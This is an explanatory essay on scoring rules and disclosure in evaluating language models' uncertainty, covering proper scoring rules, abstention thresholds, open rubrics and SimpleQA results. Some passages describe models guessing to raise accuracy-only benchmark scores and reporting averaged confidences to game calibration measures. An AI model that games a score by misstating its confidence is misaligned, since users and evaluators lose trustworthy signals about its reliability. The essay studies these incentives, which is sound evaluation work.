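# Should models be told the scoring rule when their uncertainty is being evaluated?

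## Scoring rules, calibration and what a model can be told

Language models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so anyone who relies on a model needs to know how far to trust its expressions of uncertainty. Evaluators measure this by asking questions whose answers they already know. The model either states the probability that its answer is correct or is allowed to decline to answer. The evaluator then applies a scoring rule, a formula that assigns points based on the response and the correct answer. Every such test needs a scoring rule, but the evaluator can choose whether to tell the model what it is.

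Suppose a model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened. One prompt contains only the question. Another also tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is under 75%, since an abstention counts as 75% correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared prompts of both kinds on short factual questions, mostly with small open models. The scoring note adds no information about the canal, but it can change the best response. A model with a 60% chance of being right about 1869 should answer under the first prompt, on the usual assumption that a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, and abstain under the second. An evaluator who sees only the answer and the abstention cannot tell that the model was equally uncertain both times.

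Disclosure means telling the model, in the prompt, how the evaluator will score its response. If the model isn't told, its response depends partly on how heavily its training has led it to weigh errors. But disclosure may make the response depend on how well the model works out expected scores, which is a different skill from knowing what it knows. How serious either problem is depends on the kind of response the test requires.

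### Reporting a probability

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to give an answer followed by a phrase such as "Confidence: 80%". That percentage is the model's stated confidence, which is the probability it gives, when asked, that its answer is correct. Teachers have used a similar format with students. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes multiple-choice exams in which students assign a probability to every option instead of marking one.

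The best-known rule for such reports is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if its answer is correct and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Some authors reverse the sign and treat the score as a reward, which does not change which report is best. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces this difference in convention through the literature.

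Suppose now that the model's belief is 0.7. Applied to a model, the word belief stands for the probability that its own information supports. Whether a model has such a thing, and whether its stated confidence expresses it, are questions for experiment. Granting the belief, the expected score of any report is 0.7 times its score when the answer is right plus 0.3 times its score when the answer is wrong:

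| Stated probability | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Reporting 0.7 gives the lowest expected Brier score, 0.21. Shading the number down to 0.5 or up to 0.9 raises it to 0.25. The general case needs only a line of algebra. Write q for the belief and r for the report. The expected Brier score is

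q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q − 2qr + r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the part of the expected penalty that comes from the uncertainty itself, and the report does not affect it. The reporter controls only (r − q)², which is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore best only when the reporter states their actual probability, and a scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Under a rule that is not proper, reporting some other number can give a better expected score.

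The logarithmic score, in the last column, is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what happened. With belief q and report r, the expected score is −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r), and its slope is zero only where q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which means r = q. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the score, added up over many independent questions, measures how likely the whole run of outcomes was according to the reporter's probabilities. The penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, so experimenters cap it. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) points out that the capped version is no longer strictly proper. An evaluator who tells a model that it will be graded by "the logarithmic score", but doesn't mention the cap, has disclosed a slightly different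 rule from the one in use.

### Where the rules come from

People worried that a known scoring rule would distort what forecasters report before there was a theory that answered the worry. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to verify forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. His remedy was to let forecasters know the rule but choose one that did not reward hedging. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would learn, after a little experience with the score, that he was "fooling nobody but himself".

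Leonard Savage worked out the mathematics of scoring rules for probabilities and expectations in a 1971 paper. Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory to forecasts of almost any quantity in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007).

Their central theorem can be shown on a graph when there are only two outcomes. The graph plots the expected score of each possible report against the true probability, with higher scores being better. Each report gives a straight line, because its expected score is a weighted average of its scores under the two outcomes. Under a strictly proper rule, these lines are the tangents of a bowl-shaped curve, and each touches the curve only where the true probability equals the report. Every other report's line is lower at that point, so the truthful report has the highest expected score. Any such curve yields a strictly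 proper rule, so an evaluator has an unlimited number to choose from.

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores such as the Brier score combine calibration and discrimination, which evaluators also measure separately. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true, so claims made at 70% should be true 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence.

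Brier's data illustrate the difference. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain fell on 7% of the occasions when the forecast probability was below 20%, and on 50% of the occasions when it was 80% or more. In the bands between, the frequency of rain rose with the forecast. The forecasters distinguished wetter periods from drier ones, but their high probabilities were far too high, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale. His example of ten forecasts, in which rain fell three times, can be used to illustrate the opposite fault. A forecaster who said 30% on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 on the scale defined above, which halves Brier's original, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095.

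For language models, Li and colleagues use the two standard measures, expected calibration error and AUROC. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, it was 0.48, or 48 percentage points, on a set of multi-step questions called HotpotQA. AUROC measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC uses only the order of the confidence levels, so Li and colleagues could compute it even when models replied "high", "medium" or "low".

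Any test of disclosure needs to measure both calibration and discrimination. If a sentence about scoring leads an overconfident model to subtract 20 points from every percentage it states, its calibration improves, but its discrimination is unchanged because the percentages separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

### Answering or abstaining

The other common format asks for no number. The model answers or abstains, for example by writing "I don't know". Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, where L is the error penalty. If the model's probability of being correct is p, answering is worth

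p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

on average. This exceeds the 0 points for abstaining exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the threshold t, the probability of being correct above which answering scores better than abstaining. Moon traces the general principle, to answer only above a threshold fixed by the costs, to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 on when an automatic classifier should reject a case.

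A model with a belief of 0.6 fares as follows under three penalties:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected points for answering at belief 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | abstain |

With no penalty, guessing beats abstaining however weak the guess. That is the situation in any test that counts correct answers and nothing else.

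The note in the Suez Canal example poses the same choice, although it gives partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. The same conversion works at any threshold and gives L = t/(1 − t), which is the formula for t solved for L. An evaluator can therefore describe the same incentives to a model in two ways. A question has an open rubric if it states how errors and abstentions are scored, and a closed rubric if it doesn't.

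### Why the two formats differ

In the table of penalties, the belief stays at 0.6 throughout, but the best response changes from answering to abstaining. The best probability report, by contrast, is the same under every strictly proper scoring rule. For example, the Brier and logarithmic scores penalize mistakes differently, but at a belief of 0.7 the best report under both is 0.7.

In the closing section of his 1971 paper, Savage wrote that an ideal subject responds to all proper scoring rules "in exactly the same way", and that even a person who is far from ideal can ignore the details of the contract after grasping that it rewards the truth. That person then only has to ask what their probabilities are and report them. Sono (2006) reprints much of the section with a commentary in Japanese, in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*.

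The theory also explains why one number can serve so many rules. An evaluator can take the model's stated probability and play the answer-or-abstain game for it at every threshold between 0 and 1, answering when the probability is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below. If the evaluator puts the results on a common scale and adds them with equal weight on every threshold, the total ranks reports exactly as the Brier score does. Different weights give the other proper rules. Mark Schervish proved the theorem behind this in 1989, Schlag and colleagues set it out, and Moon uses the same link between threshold scores and proper rules. The evaluator can therefore work out the model's choice at any penalty later from the probability it reported.

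An answer or an abstention shows only what the model chose at one penalty. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, a score based on a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. At a threshold of 0.75, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.7 lead to the same abstention. If the model does not know the threshold, its abstention does not even show that its belief was below 0.75, because nobody knows which threshold it applied.

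The case for disclosure differs between the two formats. In an answer-or-abstain test, a model that isn't given the penalty cannot work out the best response, however accurately it can estimate its chance of being right. When probability reports are scored by a strictly proper rule, an ideal reporter doesn't need the formula, but it does need some reason to expect that the truth will score best. A reporter who suspects that the evaluator rewards bold numbers, or cautious ones, has a reason to shift its report in that direction, even if the evaluator knows that the rule is strictly proper.

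The choice of rule still matters to the evaluator because, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. If the true frequency of correct answers is 70% across many questions, a model that always states 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and one that always states 89% does slightly better at 0.246. Under the logarithmic score the order reverses, with 0.693 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. Disclosing the formula therefore gives imperfect forecasters information that an ideal reporter would not need.

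Savage also saw that real respondents spend their effort differently from ideal ones. His example was a forecast of a game that could end in a win, a loss or a tie. If hardly any money depends on a tie, the respondent has little reason to think carefully about how likely a tie is, even though the truthful report is still the best one. Disclosing a rule can therefore affect how carefully respondents form their reports without giving them a motive to misstate what they believe.

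### Levels of disclosure

Between silence and a complete account of the scoring lie several intermediate prompts, and each gives the model something different to work with:

| What the evaluator discloses | Probability report | Answer or abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Give an answer and the probability that it is correct." | "Answer, or say that you don't know." |
| That the response is scored | Adds that the stated probability will receive a score | Adds that the reply will receive a score |
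| That truthful reporting scores best | Adds that the model's actual probability has the best expected score | No equivalent, because the best choice depends on the penalty |
| The formula | Adds that the score is the squared difference between probability and outcome, and that lower is better | Adds 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −3 for an error |
| The formula with its payoffs worked out | Adds that 70% scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong, and so on for other reports | Adds that answering pays only above a 75% chance of being correct |

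Moon's note belongs in the bottom row, since it gives both the value of an abstention and the threshold that follows from it.

Experimental economists, who pay people for accurate statements of belief, have used most of these. Schlag and colleagues describe experimenters who show participants the formula, assure them that stating their true belief maximises their expected earnings, and offer a mathematical proof on request. Others leave out the formula and let participants choose from a list of bets that the rule generates, or move a slider on a screen that shows the payoff for each outcome. According to the same survey, these methods assume, among other things, that participants understand the incentive scheme and can translate a belief into a number.

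In a passage that Sono quotes, Savage predicted that most ordinary people would not understand a rule stated in logarithms or even in squares, and he recommended tables, graphs or boldly rounded figures. He also doubted that a serious application should leave people to learn a rule from their scores alone, and asked whether there was "any point in withholding instruction". Current language models can expand a square without help, so his worry about arithmetic mostly does not apply to them. However, a model that can do the algebra may still not apply the result to its own report.

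The rows of the table do not form a simple progression. A model assured that the truth scores best has to take this on trust, and an evaluator could give the assurance falsely or by mistake. A model given the formula can check the claim, but has to work out for itself that truthful reporting is best. If a prompt supplies the formula, the assurance and a table of payoffs together, and the model's reports change, the evaluator cannot tell which of the three was responsible. Schlag and colleagues suggest that, besides supplying an incentive, a scoring rule can clarify what the experimenter wants to know. Their example is the confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with a probability the experimenter specifies. People seem to think that a 50% interval strikes the right balance between accuracy and precision, even when the experimenter requests a much higher level of confidence.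 Feedback from a suitable rule would correct this misreading.

Disclosure covers only what the prompt contains. Li and colleagues trained models on a version of the Brier score, so that the percentages the models wrote out earned better scores. On HotpotQA, this cut the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.04. A model trained this way can receive a prompt from the top row of the table, which doesn't mention scoring, and still give percentages shaped by a scoring rule.

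## Why a test-taker needs to know what an error costs

Exam candidates usually learn before they start whether a wrong answer loses marks, and they adjust how freely they guess. In a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that language models need the same information, and proposed that evaluators write the penalty for errors into each question. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It introduced the term "open rubric" and tried the idea on four leading models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

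### The argument step by step

Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on what it knows and on the penalty L for an error, which sets the threshold t = L/(1 + L). A model that doesn't know the penalty has to act as though L had some value, even if it never reasons about it. Its score then depends on both how well it judges its own chances and how close the assumed penalty is to the real one, and we can't separate these two effects from the total score alone.

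Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and know exactly the same things. On 50 questions each has a 90% chance of being right, on the other 50 each has a 30% chance, and both judge these chances perfectly. The prompt doesn't mention scoring. One model acts as though errors cost nothing and answers everything. The other acts as though an error cost a point, which puts its threshold at 50%, and skips the hard half. Their expected totals depend on the penalty the evaluator has in mind:

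| Actual penalty L | Model that answers everything | Model that skips the hard half | Either model, if it knows L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | −60 | 30 | 30 |

With no penalty, the bolder model leads by 15 points, and with a penalty of L = 3 it trails by 90. Neither gap comes from a difference in knowledge or in awareness of uncertainty, and the two models always tie if both know the penalty.

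Since L = t(1 + L), the expected gain from answering, p(1 + L) − L, equals (1 + L)(p − t). A model that answers when its belief p is below the threshold t, or abstains when p is above t, therefore loses an average of 1 + L times the distance between them. At L = 3, answering a hard question loses 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 points on average, and 50 such questions account for the whole gap of 90.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues concluded that one model can be the best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. If it doesn't, there is a trade-off between accuracy and errors, and only a model that is always right is best in general.

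Models bring habits to a test even when they aren't told the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark each response right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Such grading always favours a guess over an abstention, although the preprint's formal version of this claim assumes that the test-taker knows the scoring rule. A model may not know the rule, but its developers do, and they choose training data, methods and versions partly by benchmark scores. Guessing can therefore become a habit without any model working out that it raises scores. OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, by contrast, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. But it gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how confident a model should be before it risks an answer.

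If evaluators didn't tell models the penalty for an error, they would have to agree on its size, and Kalai and colleagues doubted that developers would accept any particular figure. The harm an error does depends on the circumstances. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. If the prompt states the penalty, nobody has to agree that it is the right one. It can be arbitrary, or even random, and the grading is still objective because every model is told the same penalty.

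### Putting the rule into words

The preprint's sample instruction gives the threshold, the penalty of t/(1 − t) points, and the points for a correct answer and for "I don't know". Such an instruction is easy to get wrong. For a threshold of 0.75, the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. An evaluator who copied the threshold of 0.75 and the penalty of 2 would give contradictory advice. Under that threshold, a model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain, but with a penalty of 2 it would gain 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average by answering.

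Kalai and colleagues suggested shorter wordings. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer earns, the prompt could include "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", along with advice to abstain when the chance of being correct is below 50%. If the test is scored by ordinary accuracy, the prompt could include "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)".

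Kalai and colleagues used a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty in their experiment because they considered its incentives easier to understand. Moon reused their template, and the note in the Suez Canal example follows it. Kalai and colleagues also tried the penalty version on a small scale and found similar performance.

All these notes contain a rule and advice derived from it, so a model can follow the advice without understanding the rule. The prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead listed the points and instructed the model to maximize its expected reward, but left it to work out the threshold. That threshold is about 99% at the largest penalty shown there, 100 points.

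### The experiment on four models

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed the set to test whether models "know what they know". They grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and their ideal model gets as many questions right as possible without attempting those it is unsure of. But none of this appears in the question, and developers often report only the percentage correct.

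The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, queried in February 2026 with default settings. In the closed condition, they received only the question. In the open condition, they also received a note with a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. When the threshold was 0, the note included an instruction never to abstain.

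Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to learn whether each kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. In this method, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. When the stated penalty is zero, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

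The scores below are averages per question, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error:

| Model | Method | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | single answer | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | two answers compared | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | single answer | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
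| GPT-5 | two answers compared | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | single answer | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | two answers compared | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | single answer | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | two answers compared | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

At L = 0 the score is plain accuracy, and the drop from L = 0 to L = 1 in the closed columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, comparing two answers cut that share from 28% to 9% but also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. The method lowered closed accuracy for all four models, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it, even though it raised every score under the open rubric.

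An undisclosed penalty would also have encouraged the method. In the closed L = 1 column, the method improves all four scores by 7 to 23 points out of 100. The open rubric adds the result at L = 0, where the method switches from abstaining to choosing an answer. The switch is legitimate, since a system can only adapt to the stakes if it can see them. But the gain at L = 0 comes from picking the better of two answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the models recognize their own uncertainty.

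The single-answer rows bear more directly on disclosure. At L = 1, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14. Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.03. These gains are at least part of what the models lost without that information.

Claude Opus 4.5 also gained at L = 0. Its closed scores imply that it answered 37% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining third. When the note told it that errors carried no penalty, it answered 46% correctly, and its accuracy gap with Grok 4 shrank from 12 points to 3. Most of the original gap came from its readiness to abstain. Kalai and colleagues warned against reading the table as a controlled comparison between models, because they did not tune the settings or equalize the cost, but this change occurs within a single model.

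At the higher penalties, disclosure helped a good deal and still left every model below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Moon reprints the single-answer scores under the open rubric. The closed scores here are estimates from the table above, since a closed prompt is the same at every penalty and the shares of right and wrong answers therefore stay fixed:

| Model | L = 3, closed (estimate) | L = 3, open | L = 9, closed (estimate) | L = 9, open |
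|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, but not by enough. A score of −1.50 at L = 9 means that Gemini 3 Pro answered at least a sixth of the questions wrong, despite instructions to answer only when its chance of being right was above 90%. Kalai and colleagues read the negative scores as strong overconfidence. However, a model could also estimate its chances accurately but fail to apply the threshold. Moon set out to test this distinction in smaller models.

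### How GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini

Two OpenAI models provide the clearest case of a ranking that depended on whether the models were told the scoring rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, first compared them on SimpleQA with no rule stated. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer model, listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and did not answer the other 52%. OpenAI argued that ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first and hides its errors.

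For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again and added a condition in which the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty:

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | rule unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | rule unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | "no penalty" stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | "no penalty" stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

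When the scoring rule was unstated, o4-mini was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points once the rule was stated. Both differences are statistically significant (P < 0.01). Telling the models the rule hardly affected o4-mini, which was already answering nearly everything. GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions, and its accuracy across all questions rose by 5.8 percentage points.

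These figures also show that GPT-5-mini had been good at choosing when to abstain. When the rule was unstated, it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. If its accuracy on those questions stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the additional ones it answered (5.8 out of 61.7). Its earlier abstentions had still lowered its closed accuracy score.

The closed ranking also depends on the penalty for an error, which neither model knew. If a correct answer gains one point and an error loses L points, GPT-5-mini's closed score per hundred questions is 16.0 − 20.8L and o4-mini's is 20.6 − 76.8L. GPT-5-mini is ahead when L is above about 0.08. At L = 1, the scores are −4.8 and −56.2.

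The comparison establishes that o4-mini's lead in closed accuracy came from its willingness to guess, but not that GPT-5-mini could work out from the points alone when guessing would improve its expected score. The zero-penalty note includes an instruction not to abstain, so GPT-5-mini may simply have followed it. Removing "I don't know" from the permitted answers might have had much the same effect.

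### Exams that penalize guessing

Exam boards have had this problem for much longer. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues list exams that penalize wrong answers or give partial credit for blanks: India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The instructions on these exams state the scoring clearly, and many candidates know how confident they need to be for a guess to be worthwhile. Candidates who knew that errors were penalized, but not by how much, could fairly complain about the grading.

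The traditional penalty in multiple-choice tests, known as formula scoring, is meant to make blind guessing worthless. A wrong answer to a question with k options loses 1/(k − 1) points. With five options the penalty is a quarter of a point, and a blind guess earns 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 on average. The threshold for answering is therefore 1/k. The option a candidate thinks most likely always has a probability of at least 1/k, so choosing it never gives a lower expected mark than leaving the question blank.

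Under formula scoring, a candidate may therefore leave a question blank for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, such as misunderstanding the rule, underestimating a hunch or disliking the thought of losing marks. Suppose a student feels the loss of a point twice as strongly as the gain of one. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, this student answers only when the chance of being right is above one in three, even though answering gains marks on average whenever it is above one in five. After ruling out one option of five, the student has a one-in-four chance and leaves the question blank, giving up an average of a sixteenth of a point. A bolder student with the same knowledge and the same instructions would answer.

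David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel analysed formula scoring as a decision problem in 1993. They concluded that it is very hard to write adequate instructions for test-takers who misjudge their chances or have goals besides the highest expected mark, and they favoured simply counting correct answers. If test-takers know that errors carry no penalty, they should all answer every question, so their attitude to risk doesn't affect their marks. This works well for testing knowledge, but it doesn't work for testing uncertainty, because if everyone answers every question, the evaluator learns nothing about who was unsure.

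The same difficulty arises when a model knows the penalty. If a test-taker gives a lost point w times the weight of a gained one, answering seems worthwhile when the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed wL, where L is the stated penalty. A model trained to treat false statements as especially bad could behave as though w were 2. At a stated penalty of 1, it would then abstain until its chance of being right passed two thirds. A model with no such aversion that underestimated its odds by half would make exactly the same choices, because halving the odds has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Testing several penalties doesn't separate the two explanations, because they predict the same choices at every level.

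Disclosing the scoring rule removes the need to guess L, but whether a test-taker answers still depends on both how likely it thinks it is to be right and how much weight it gives to errors. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the four models erred in the opposite direction from the cautious student. They answered too often when penalties were high, as if they overestimated their odds of being right or gave lost points less than full weight.

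### The objection from realistic use

People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a model a question. Kalai and colleagues grant that closed rubrics therefore have more "ecological validity", meaning that the test is closer to actual use. They add that a closed test with penalties suited to each context could also measure how well a model judges the seriousness of an error, though they note that different harms are hard to assess.

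A model that needs a percentage in the prompt before it can decide whether to guess is of limited use to someone asking about a medicine. Users who do signal what they want tend to use ordinary words. One of the preprint's prompts asked for Kalai's birthday and told the model to respond only if it knew. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It had all the information about the scoring that it needed, because the prompt made clear that a guess was unwelcome.

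But most closed tests do not measure judgement of stakes, because their questions don't indicate what the stakes are. Nothing in a question about a vice president's years in office shows whether the answer is for a pub quiz or an encyclopedia. If the evaluator then deducts a point for each error, the model could not have inferred, however good its judgement, that the penalty would be 1 and not a tenth or 3. A closed test of this ability would need questions of similar difficulty with visibly different consequences, and penalties that informed people would accept for each. It would also need a separate measure of the model's beliefs, because a model could abstain on the question about the medicine either because it judged the danger soundly or because it didn't know the answer.

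An evaluator can get a separate measure by running the same questions with an open rubric, and GPT-5-mini's results allow a rough version of this. Its closed responses score better than its attempt to answer everything if the penalty for an error is above about 0.10, and better than answering nothing if the penalty is below about 0.77. Overall, its unprompted caution on SimpleQA suits penalties between those values. o4-mini answered almost everything, and its closed responses score better than answering nothing only if the penalty is below about 0.27. These ranges describe how the two models behave by default, and the evaluator can report them without claiming that any one penalty was correct.

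The objection is stronger against the claim that open rubrics will make models more reliable in ordinary use. An open test measures what a model does when a note states the scoring rule. As GPT-5-mini's recovery shows, a model that abstains readily without the note no longer loses points for it. This removes a reason for developers to train caution away, but does not give them a reason to train it in. A model could respond perfectly to every stated penalty and still guess freely when a user states none. An evaluator can check for this only by leaving the note out. That test measures default behaviour under a penalty the evaluator chose, so a poor score does not by itself show that the model misjudged its chances of being right.

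### Why probability reports are different

The argument doesn't apply to probability reports, because under a strictly proper scoring rule the model doesn't have to guess a hidden penalty. Suppose the two imaginary models from the 100-question test are scored by such a rule and give a probability with each answer, but the prompt doesn't state the formula. Both now write 90% on the easy half and 30% on the hard half. If the evaluator then counts only the answers whose probability clears the threshold for a given penalty, the totals are 60, 40 and 30 points at penalties of 0, 1 and 3, the same as for models that knew the penalty in advance.

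Kalai and colleagues gave several reasons for letting models choose between answering and abstaining instead of reporting probabilities, even though probability reports might seem to make open rubrics unnecessary. Stated probabilities can sound odd in conversation, such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A user who ignores low-confidence warnings may be better off not seeing the answer at all. In the *Nature* version, they also pointed out that calibration error is a poor measure of false answers. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if it is always right.

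The preprint proposes "behavioral calibration" as an alternative. A model is behaviorally calibrated if, at each stated threshold, it answers when its chance of being correct is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. An evaluator can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. The check only works if the model knows the threshold, so it requires an open rubric.

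## When the best-scoring report differs from the belief

A stated error penalty is useful because a model can respond to it. The main argument against disclosure starts from the same fact. If a model adapts its response to the scoring, the evaluator may end up measuring how well it adapts, when the aim was to learn what it believes. The argument runs as follows:

1. The evaluator wants to know the model's belief.
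2. A model that knows the scoring rule can look for the report with the best expected score.
3. That report may differ from the belief.
4. The score may therefore measure how well the model searched for points.

If a prompt tells a model to get the best score it can, and a number other than its belief has the best expected score, then reporting that number is a correct response to the prompt and need not involve any intent to deceive. This argument applies mainly to probability reports, because in an answer-or-abstain test the response is supposed to change with the penalty.

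An ideal reporter looking for the best-scoring report will report what it believes, but only if the announced rule is strictly proper and the reporter cares about nothing but its expected score.

### Rules that reward a misstatement

An evaluator might replace the Brier score with the absolute error, which is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring. If a model believes an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, the expected error of a report r is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls as r rises. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, and reporting 1.0 gives 0.30. The best report for any belief above one half is 100%, so a model that knows the rule has reason to report 100% whether it thinks an answer is 55% or 95% likely to be correct.

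Keeping the absolute-error rule secret might preserve the model's honest report of 0.7, but that report would still score worse on average than a false claim of certainty. So absolute error is a bad measure of belief whether or not the model knows about it.

Calibration error is a harder case because evaluators use it often and with good reason. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly can get a calibration error of zero by stating 60% confidence on every question, though its AUROC is then only 0.5.

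Suppose this model has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of the questions and a 30% chance on the other 50, and knows it. If it reports truthfully, luck will still move the share of right answers in each half away from 90% and 30%, by about 3 and 5 percentage points on average. Its expected calibration error is therefore about 0.04. If it says 60% throughout, good luck in one half can offset bad luck in the other, and the average error falls to about 0.03. The Brier score correctly ranks the truthful reports as better, with an expected score of 0.15 compared with 0.24 for the constant ones.

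Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that every calibration measure known before theirs has this weakness. Under those measures, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. A model could therefore benefit from averaging its reports even if it misjudged its overall accuracy.

In their most extreme example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and the evaluator calculates the gap between reports and outcomes separately for each distinct number reported. No two truthful reports are the same, so the evaluator compares each one with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the error is at least a third however long the test is. If a forecaster always says 50%, the error shrinks towards zero as the test gets longer. Sorting reports into bands, as evaluators of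 language models do, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

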